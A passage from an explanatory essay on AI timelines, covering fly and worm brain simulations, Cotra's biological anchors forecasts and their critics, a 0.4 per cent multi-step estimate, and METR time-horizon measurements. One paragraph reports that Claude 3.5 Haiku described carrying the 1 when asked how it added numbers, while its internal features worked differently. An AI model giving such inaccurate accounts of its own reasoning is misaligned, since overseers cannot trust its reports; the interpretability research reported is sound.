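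BAAIWorm's developers tested it at three levels. They compared five simulated neurons with electrical recordings from real ones and the model's overall neural activity with recordings of living worms, and they checked its path towards food. For the second test, they calculated how strongly each pair of neurons rose and fell together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error between the simulated and real values was 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28, so the match was only rough. This test was also less demanding than a prediction would be, because they had adjusted the synapses until the activity looked right. The model leaves out more than half the neurons and all the neuropeptides, and it reproduces one behaviour.

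*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) took almost the opposite approach with the fruit fly. Its model included about 127,000 neurons, but each one was extremely simple. If neuron A connects to neuron B through 30 synapses, each pulse from A moves B's voltage by 30 small steps, up or down depending on the transmitter A probably uses. The voltage leaks away between pulses, and B fires if it reaches a threshold. The researchers could adjust only one number, the size of the step.

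When they activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons in the model, a motor neuron that extends the feeding tube fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring. They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its feeding tube, then tested each type by activating it with light in living flies. Flies extended the tube for 10 of the 11 types the model predicted, but for only 4 of the other 95.

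The model made 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. But it is much harder to name 11 types and be right about 10 of them, and the model did this for living animals without training on their behaviour. It wrongly predicted no effect for one type of neuron that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every simulated neuron is silent until something activates it, so that neuron had nothing to inhibit.

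In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, which Shiu had joined, connected this model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have linked a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which the simulated brain controls the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these affects movement, and separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move the legs. Visual signals enter the brain but have little effect on what the fly does. The company does not claim to have proved that wiring alone is enough to produce a fly's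 behaviour.

An experiment at the University of Washington shows why a lifelike walk is weak evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's neural wiring to a fly's simulated body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The trained network had done all the learning, and a random network could have replaced the worm's wiring.

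Even without such training, very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Real worms switch between crawling forwards and backwards at seemingly random times. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes earlier models that used randomness to reproduce this switching, and others that reproduced it without any. The tests on living flies are therefore the best evidence from any of these projects, because Shiu and colleagues made predictions about individual types of neuron that could easily have been wrong.

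By October 2026, the reader's remark was still partly true, because nobody had reproduced everything a worm does, 40 years after the map. Copying a human brain would be much harder. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish, but at $100 each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. If copying a brain were the only way to achieve human-level machine intelligence, it would be reasonable to forecast a wait of many decades.

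### Building without understanding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, argued in 2020 that building brain-inspired AI is much easier than understanding the brain. He suggested that much of an adult brain's complexity comes from what it has learned. Someone building a similar system needs to know only how the brain learns and can let the system learn the rest, while someone trying to understand the brain must also explain what it has learned.

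An artificial network can be much harder to understand than the program that trains it. Karpathy's program nanoGPT trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code, which a programmer can read in an afternoon. The trained model has 124 million weights, and no one can tell what it will do by reading them.

The argument depends on how much of the brain's ability comes from learning. Byrnes thinks that most of the brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while Zador emphasises the circuits that animals have at birth. If Zador is right, builders who want a brain-like system would have to find those circuits too. Byrnes also shows only that the brain's learning method is relatively easy to discover. Discovering it might still take decades, though builders who are content with a different method don't need it.

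Language models support the more general point that people can build a system before they can explain it. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024 and had been selling access to it for months before its researchers traced, in 2025, how it adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the size of the sum, another determines that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

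Engineers understood some things, such as how to compute the slopes for gradient descent and how error falls as networks grow. They could improve their methods by measuring the results, without a theory of how the trained network produced them.

### What Yudkowsky's posts implied

In 2008 Yudkowsky seemed to think that this approach would fail. He wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need a concept of lift. He listed several proposals for AI, including running the best available neural network algorithms on powerful computers, and described them all as ways to convince yourself that you can build an intelligence without understanding it. He accepted that two of the proposals, an exact mechanical copy of the brain and artificial evolution, would work.

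Critics have since argued that he was plainly wrong, because neural networks reached a high level of ability without the kind of theory he asked for. One critic cited the Montgolfier brothers, who had seen cloth rise over a fire and thought smoke was lifting it. Their theory was mistaken, but their hot-air balloon flew in 1783. On this view, people can often succeed through observation and repeated trials.

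His defenders reply that he never called neural networks impossible. He may have meant only that copying a brain and rerunning evolution were each certain to work eventually, while the other proposals might not work. Some add that he was criticising the scaling up of networks that run a fixed algorithm, whereas modern training uses gradient descent to find new algorithms. Gradient descent involves no understanding and needs enormous amounts of data and computation, which fits his claim that building without understanding is inefficient. Others think that researchers understand trained networks better than either side admits.

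Yudkowsky's defenders are right about what he literally wrote, but his critics have the better case on timelines. Someone reading him in 2008 would have come away expecting large neural networks to fail without a theory of intelligence, and that expectation would have badly misled anyone who based a forecast on it. His point about inefficiency still stands, but companies proved willing to pay for the inefficiency.

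### Candidates for a missing feature

Even if builders don't need to understand the brain, they may still lack something important in its design. The blog post *Why Brains Beat AI* suggests three candidates: thousands of mechanisms for processing information, a structure that keeps changing, and the ability to learn from others. It says only that each may be necessary for general AI, so both of Kokotajlo's conditions still need to be shown to hold.

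Learning from others is the least convincing candidate, because language models learn most of their abilities from what people have written. The thousands of mechanisms are hard to assess as a group. Some probably matter, but the fly model predicted feeding behaviour well even though it left out nearly all of them.

The strongest candidate is continual learning, or learning during use. A person's synapses change every day, but developers normally fix a language model's weights when training ends. The model can use its current text but retains nothing from it once that text is gone.

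New learning can destroy old learning, which complicates the obvious remedy of continuing to train the model during use. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network with two inputs and the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ might have learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights equal to 1. If it is then trained to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0, gradient descent raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ alone, because its input is 0. The network now gives the right answer to the new question but answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both answers correctly, and training on both examples together would have found them.

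Brains may avoid it in a similar way. In 1995 the psychologist James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex over time, mixed with older ones. Developers can likewise mix old data into new training, but doing so for every user after every conversation would be expensive.

An easier substitute is for a model to write notes and read them later, as a person with a poor memory might keep a diary. This works for facts and instructions, but less well for the feel of a job, which people often cannot put into words. The amount of text is another difficulty. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words on each of 250 working days takes in 5 million words in a year, or nearly 7 million tokens. A model that can read a million tokens at once would have to rely on summaries for most of that.

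Developers can also replace a model instead of teaching it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the simulated humanoid test, but it was a new version of the model, not one that had learned on the job. Frequent replacement can spread general skills quickly, but it won't teach a model how a particular office works.

Continual learning therefore plausibly meets the first condition, at least for jobs in which people improve over months, but the case that it meets the second is weaker. Engineers already know how to change a network's weights. They haven't yet worked out how to do so cheaply, for many users, without damaging what the network can already do. That could take a long time, but nothing about the brain shows that it will take decades. The brain simulations don't offer a shortcut either, since Eon Systems says its 2026 simulated fly largely lacks learning and plasticity.

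### Where networks and brains converge

Training sometimes produces brain-like features that nobody put into an artificial network, which suggests that brains and these networks have something important in common. When researchers train a network to recognise photographs, units in its first layer usually come to respond to edges at particular angles. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons that do the same in the visual cortex of cats around 1960. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to the same pictures.

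Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found something similar for language in 2022. They compared the internal activity of many language models with brain recordings from 102 people who read the same sentences. The better a model was at predicting words from their context, the more closely its activity tended to match the brain's. They described this convergence as partial.

To make such comparisons, researchers fit a formula that converts a network's activity into predicted brain activity, then test it on words or pictures not used in the fitting. The test guards against coincidence, but two systems can carry the same information and still process it differently. The digital sphinx is an extreme cautionary example of what a fitted connection between two systems can achieve.

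*Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022) attributes the resemblance partly to convergence and partly to inspiration from neurobiology. Kunihiko Fukushima, for example, based an early layered network for vision on Hubel and Wiesel's findings. The article lists language first among the human abilities that make up "the gap". Language models have since closed much of that gap in performance, whether or not they process language as people do.

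In July 2026 Gurnee and others reported a structure in an AI model that resembles a global workspace, a term from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of the human mind. In this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and a few items at a time enter a shared workspace that makes them available to all the other processes. For example, a person who hears her name across a noisy room can at once turn round, remember the speaker and think of a reply.

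A structure like this would be useful to any system that has to combine many skills, so evolution and training could each have produced it separately. That would weaken the claim that networks lack the brain's overall organisation. But sharing information in a similar way does not show that a model has the other features of human thought, let alone consciousness. Models trained on human writing may also pick up patterns from people that a different kind of training would not produce.

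## Forecasts that start from the brain

The argument from difference depends on an estimate of how long it takes to build a mind by other means. Some forecasters start with a biological anchor, which is a quantity from biology, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and use it as a guide to how much computation AI will need. They then work out when people will be able to afford that much.

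In 1988, Moravec worked out how much computation the retina does, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10¹³ operations per second. From the trend in computer speeds, he expected supercomputers to be that fast by about 2010, so he predicted human-level AI for around that year. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but nobody knew how to give them human-level intelligence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 he moved his prediction to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method in about 2000 and expected human-level AI in the late 2020s.

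Moravec's method covers the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She called a model transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Six anchors

Four of her six estimates use one formula:

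training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*⁰·⁸

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. A language model takes in three or four words in that time. *P* is the number of weights, and *K* × *P*⁰·⁸ is the number of pieces of data the model has to learn from, so a network with ten times as many weights needs about 6.3 times as much data. *H* is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the network has helped.

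The computation needed for training depends heavily on the horizon. If *F* is 10¹⁶ and the model needs 20 trillion pieces of data, training takes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with a horizon of one second and about 6 × 10³⁶ FLOP with a horizon of one year.

The figures in the next table come from *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Each weight is the probability Cotra gave to that anchor being the right guide.

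| Anchor | What it assumes AI will need | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in a brain's first 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 35%, shared with the long horizon |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
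| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 35%, shared with the short horizon |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor treats a human's growth to adulthood as a training run. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Cotra thought AI would need far more, for two reasons. Training AlphaStar to play a computer game had taken 10²³ FLOP, so a requirement of 10²⁴ would have put transformative AI almost within reach in 2020. Human artefacts are also usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Her median estimate was 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the brain's total.

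The neural network anchors start from how fast the brain runs rather than how it learned. Cotra set *F* at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, because the network designs of 2020 seemed cruder than evolved ones. She estimated the number of weights from existing networks, which perform 1 to 100 FLOP per weight per input. A model working at human speed might process anywhere from one input every ten seconds to ten inputs a second. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ weights, and she took 3 × 10¹⁴ as the median, slightly below her figure for the brain's synapse count.

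She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer service calls could learn mostly by predicting the next word, with feedback after about a second, even though a call lasts minutes. But some human abilities might take much longer to train, because natural selection shaped them over generations that each lasted years. Her main example was the ability to learn new skills efficiently.

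The genome anchor assumes feedback as slow as the long-horizon network's, but a network with far fewer weights. A smaller network needs less training data, so the genome anchor's median estimate is ten thousand times lower.

### From a requirement to a year

Cotra combined three trends to estimate what developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the output of the world's largest economy. Together these multiply effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, by about 2.5 each year:

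2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 2.5

At that rate, developers gain a factor of ten every two and a half years. For each year, Cotra calculated how much of her distribution of requirements they could afford. This gave probabilities of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

These are dates when somebody could afford the training, and a working system might take longer. Cotra thought the early probabilities were too high because unforeseen obstacles, such as regulation, could cause delays. She thought the later ones were too low because by then researchers would probably have found better methods than enlarging the networks of 2020.

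The economic inputs matter as much as the biological ones. In 2022 a forecasting tournament, the XPT, asked participants about several of the economic inputs, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. If her anchors are kept but the participants' median answers replace hers, the probability by 2050 falls from about 46 per cent to about 20. The participants expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but they also expected computation to get cheaper more slowly, and the slower fall in price explains much of the gap.

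### Where the differences between brains and machines enter

The difference in material affects the price of chips and *F*, the computation needed to match a brain. The difference in layout affects the number of weights, which Cotra based on existing networks rather than the brain's wiring. The human advantage in data efficiency affects the exponent, the horizon and *K*. The long horizons and the genome anchor reflect natural selection, since they allow for abilities that evolution refined over many generations. The evolution anchor represents blind search. Recombination has no term of its own, and the engineers' habit of sharing ideas is reflected only in how fast algorithms improve.

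Each difference therefore adds some orders of magnitude to the computation required, and each order of magnitude adds some years to the forecast. Suppose the brain does ten times as much useful computation as Cotra assumed. *F* is then ten times as large, the network has ten times as many weights, and it needs 6.3 times as much data, so training takes 63 times as much computation. With available computation growing tenfold every two and a half years, the delay is about four and a half years. A tenfold mistake about neurons, which is easy to make, therefore doesn't turn a short timeline into a long one.

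If a machine had to simulate the brain's metabolism, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the requirement would grow by about 18 orders of magnitude. This would add 45 years if growth never slowed, and longer because it would slow. Chirimuuta's argument would then support a wait of at least several decades.

The weights on the anchors can also change the date a lot. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each anchor is a single number rather than a range, and split the 35 points evenly between short and long horizons. Suppose also that in 2025 a developer can afford a training run worth 10²⁷ FLOP by 2020 standards, and that this amount grows 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, then 1.8-fold a year.

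| Anchor | Affordable in about | Total probability, Cotra's weights | Total after moving 20 points from medium horizon to evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 2038 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Genome | 2040 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Medium horizon | 2045 | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 80% | 60% |
| Evolution | 2070 | 90% | 90% |

The median moves from 2045 to 2055 with no change in chips, budgets or algorithms. In Cotra's own calculation, the anchors are wide, overlapping ranges, so the same change would have a more gradual effect.

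Someone persuaded by the 2008 comment could go further and put all the weight on evolution. On these assumptions, the date would be about 2070, within one lifetime. But that date depends on chip prices falling steadily for another half century, and nobody has good grounds to be confident that they will.

### The 2022 revision and the limits of growth

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050.

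Her main reason was that she no longer thought the system had to do almost everything a remote worker can do, including science. She came to think that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help to build the rest. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers that made the work ten times as fast would reduce this to one year. Such systems might also not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible.

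The new figures imply that the probability of transformative AI having arrived rises by 3.75 percentage points per year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point per year in the 2040s. A commenter found the drop too steep. Cotra replied that the probability was rising quickly because spending was rising quickly from a low base. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, she said, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and find it hard to keep increasing the amount.

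Spending has since grown fast enough to bring that limit closer. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of a later model by Tom Davidson, reports that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Each year, spending rose about 2.5-fold and hardware gave 35 to 60 per cent more computation per dollar. The update predicts that this pace will last only until around 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

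The pace therefore cannot continue across all the orders of magnitude in Cotra's range. At 4.5-fold growth a year, ten orders of magnitude take about 15 years. If spending grew 2.5-fold in each of those years, it would rise nearly a millionfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, and a million times that is more than three times the world's annual output. If the budget stayed fixed and chips improved by 50 per cent a year, the same ten orders of magnitude would take 57 years.

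Better algorithms could partly make up for slower growth in computing. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so the slowdown may also slow algorithmic progress. The chance of reaching human-level AI in a given year is therefore probably highest during the boom and lower afterwards, unless AI systems are by then doing enough of the research to make up for the lost growth.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

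In a 2021 imaginary dialogue with Moravec and his successors, Yudkowsky argued that the whole method was unsound. He wrote that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know almost nothing about the last.

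Yudkowsky also argued that machines will use computation differently from brains, so a computation total taken from biology doesn't constrain them. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts when AI will arrive from when computers could draw that much power. A fast processor can carry out the parallel work of slow neurons one step at a time, but slow parts working in parallel can't speed up a task in which every step depends on the one before. He was confident that people who understood intelligence could build a mind that used less computation than the brain.

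If he is right, the brain's totals may be far above what AI needs. His objection weakens Cotra's estimates, but it doesn't support the view that human-level AI will take a long time because machines work differently from brains.

A dispute in the comments on Cotra's 2022 update illustrates the problem. That year a DeepMind team published the Chinchilla result, which showed that developers could get better models from the same amount of computation by training smaller networks on more data. In Cotra's framework, this improvement pointed to a later date, because her method sets the size of the network by reference to the brain, and the result meant that a network of a given size needed more data than she had assumed. One commenter thought it absurd that a more efficient way to train should lengthen a timeline. The complaint seems right, at least for anyone who cares about performance rather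 than matching the brain's size.

The main reply came from Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he had described Cotra's work as the forecast he found most informative. He thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions that the report doesn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had found but still considered the method useful for setting limits. Enlarging the networks of 2020 is a crude route to transformative AI. If it works, a cleverer route can only bring the date forward, so the year the crude route becomes affordable is a rough latest date for transformative AI.

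This is a good defence of a modest claim. It makes the anchors evidence that human-level machine intelligence won't take lifetimes to achieve, which is their most direct bearing on the 2008 comment. But the limit holds only if enlarging those networks would eventually work and prices keep falling. Cotra herself left a 10 per cent chance that every anchor was too low.

### How the forecast has aged

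In a February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten attributes the late median mostly to an assumption unrelated to biology. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but they improved by about 200 per cent a year. Over five years, the first rate makes training about four times as efficient and the second about 240 times.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she expected slower progress on general abilities than on a narrow, well-defined test. Progress on general abilities turned out to be faster. Later research found that algorithms improve fastest on the hardest tasks, where the easy gains have not yet run out. According to Astral Codex Ten,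 Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her forecast.

Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast date. The high and low anchors roughly cancel each other out, and he couldn't tell whether this reflects good judgement or luck.

*Takeoff speeds update* applies newer figures to Davidson's model, one of this kind in which AI systems speed up research. The model originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Replacing its growth rates with measured ones brings this forward to late 2034. Also assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks brings it forward to late 2028. After allowing for a range of scenarios, the update's final estimate is about 2030. The measured growth rates are fairly solid,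 but the 2.5 per cent is a guess within a range of 1 to 10 per cent.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* rejects Alexander's diagnosis, arguing that the method failed and not just one number. Nematodes supply more than 90 per cent of the computation in the evolution anchor, yet how much worms think has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. The critique argues that a method that accepts such a figure deserves little trust elsewhere, and that it cannot be defended by saying that a bad high estimate cancels a bad low one.

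They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's predicted change of method has happened. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses more computation when the model runs instead of during training. The critic considers this the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks it was too small to matter on a scale of a dozen orders of magnitude. A commenter agreed with Alexander, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

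The critic is right that the evolution anchor has a weak rationale, but Alexander better explains the error in the date. Correcting the growth rates removes most of the gap between Cotra's median and current forecasts. That doesn't prove the corrected model right, because transformative AI has not arrived and the current forecasts could also be wrong.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, provides a rough test of the lifetime anchor. The critic's essay cites an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model. If algorithms had become 240 times as efficient since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, the median of the lifetime anchor. By October 2026, no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had followed. This is only mild evidence against the anchor, because the anchor covers a range of values and new technology takes time to spread.

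Some successors no longer use the brain to set the computation requirement. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that uses the length of the coding tasks AI can already complete to estimate how much effective computation an automated programmer needs.

### An estimate below 1 per cent

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2023 paper for an Open Philanthropy contest. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. They counted AI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at or below the cost of a person. They divided the path to such AI into ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

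| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| They develop cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
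| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Two of the lowest probabilities concern familiar differences between brains and machines. Learning speed matters because people take about twenty years to reach adult competence. If a machine had to practise in the real world at the same pace, its developers would have almost no time for a second attempt before 2043.

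The cost step depends on how much computation human-level work takes. At Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, one B200 chip is more than fast enough, and at an assumed rent of $5 an hour it already meets the $25 limit. At his high figure, the machine needs 22 chips and costs $110 an hour. If each neuron needed its own deep network, as in the study by Beniaguev and colleagues, the cost would be about $2.2 million an hour. A 16 per cent probability therefore makes sense for someone who thinks the computation must be near or above the top of Carlsmith's range, or that chips will be used very inefficiently.

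Critics object to multiplying the probabilities of so many steps, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to set each probability too low because they find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have succeeded. For instance, AI that could do any intellectual job could help to design robots and chip factories. People also tend to overlook routes that skip a step. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and got roughly 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination the following year.

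Such a product is very sensitive to the probabilities that go into it. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58 per cent. If every step had a probability of 80 per cent, the result would be 11 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would be 35 per cent. Multiplying them is valid if all ten steps are necessary and each probability properly takes the earlier steps into account, so critics have to show which steps are unnecessary or which numbers are too low.

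Several steps are unnecessary for human-level machine intelligence as most people in this debate understand it. A machine that matched people at intellectual work would not need robots, and the first one would not need a massive expansion of chip production. Without these two steps, the estimate rises from 0.4 to about 1.4 per cent. Dropping the cost limit of $25 an hour as well raises it to about 9 per cent. So even on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers, most of the improbability comes from requiring machines that are not only as intelligent as people but also cheap, plentiful and physically capable.

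The first three years have mostly gone better for AI than the low probabilities would suggest. On cost, *Takeoff speeds update* describes a test of AI research engineering released in November 2024 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The best models of the time matched the scores of human experts who had about four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost. People did better with more time, so the result is better evidence of the price of work that machines can already do than of when they will be able to do the rest.

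The growth in training computation also suggests that companies are willing to pay for a large expansion of chips and power. None of the five possible disruptions has derailed progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding all five until 2043 at about 38 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, three years without one raise the chance to about 44 per cent. The performance of robots is the clearest support for their caution, since the best program in the real-world RoboDojo trials of 2026 still failed nearly nine times in ten.

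## Forecasts that start from measured progress and expert opinion

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast started from the brain and put transformative AI at around 2050. She now works at METR, and in late 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her among several forecasters alarmed by how fast AI was improving.

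Many forecasters now avoid estimates based on the brain, because these can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Some instead plot AI systems' performance against their release dates and extend the trend to the level they want to forecast. New models provide more data every few months.

This method partly accounts for the differences between brains and machines. If a difference has been holding engineers back, the trend is already slower because of it. But the method can miss a difference that starts to matter later, such as one that affects only work lasting months.

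The forecaster also has to decide what level is enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concedes in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that it's unclear what score on the best-known measure would mean AI can replace programmers, or whether any finite score would.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do them. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

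METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI system. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

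The AI system then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to them:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in minutes, and *α* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit that system's results. At a 50 per cent chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. If we invent values of 4.8 for *α* and 0.6 for *β*, log₂ *t* is 8 and the horizon is 256 minutes. At an 80 per cent chance the left side is 1.39, and the horizon drops to about 52 minutes.

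A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system works on the tasks, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. A system may consistently solve some tasks at its 50 per cent horizon and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in an early version of the measurements. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

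### Horizons from 2023 to 2026

The first four figures in the next table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from a news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information about METR's newer set of tasks.

| Model | Date | Horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
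| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026, when METR added it | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024, though in March 2026 METR corrected an error that had affected its measurements. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months.

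METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the tasks it used until May 2026. A system's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR can estimate it well only if the system fails enough of the long tasks. If the system solves nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of results, and the horizon could be 20 hours or 200. This problem had begun to appear with Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

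In November 2026 METR published a new version of the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, so a horizon of a working week is less certain than one of 40 minutes.

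Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 falls within this easier range, but later progress does not. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

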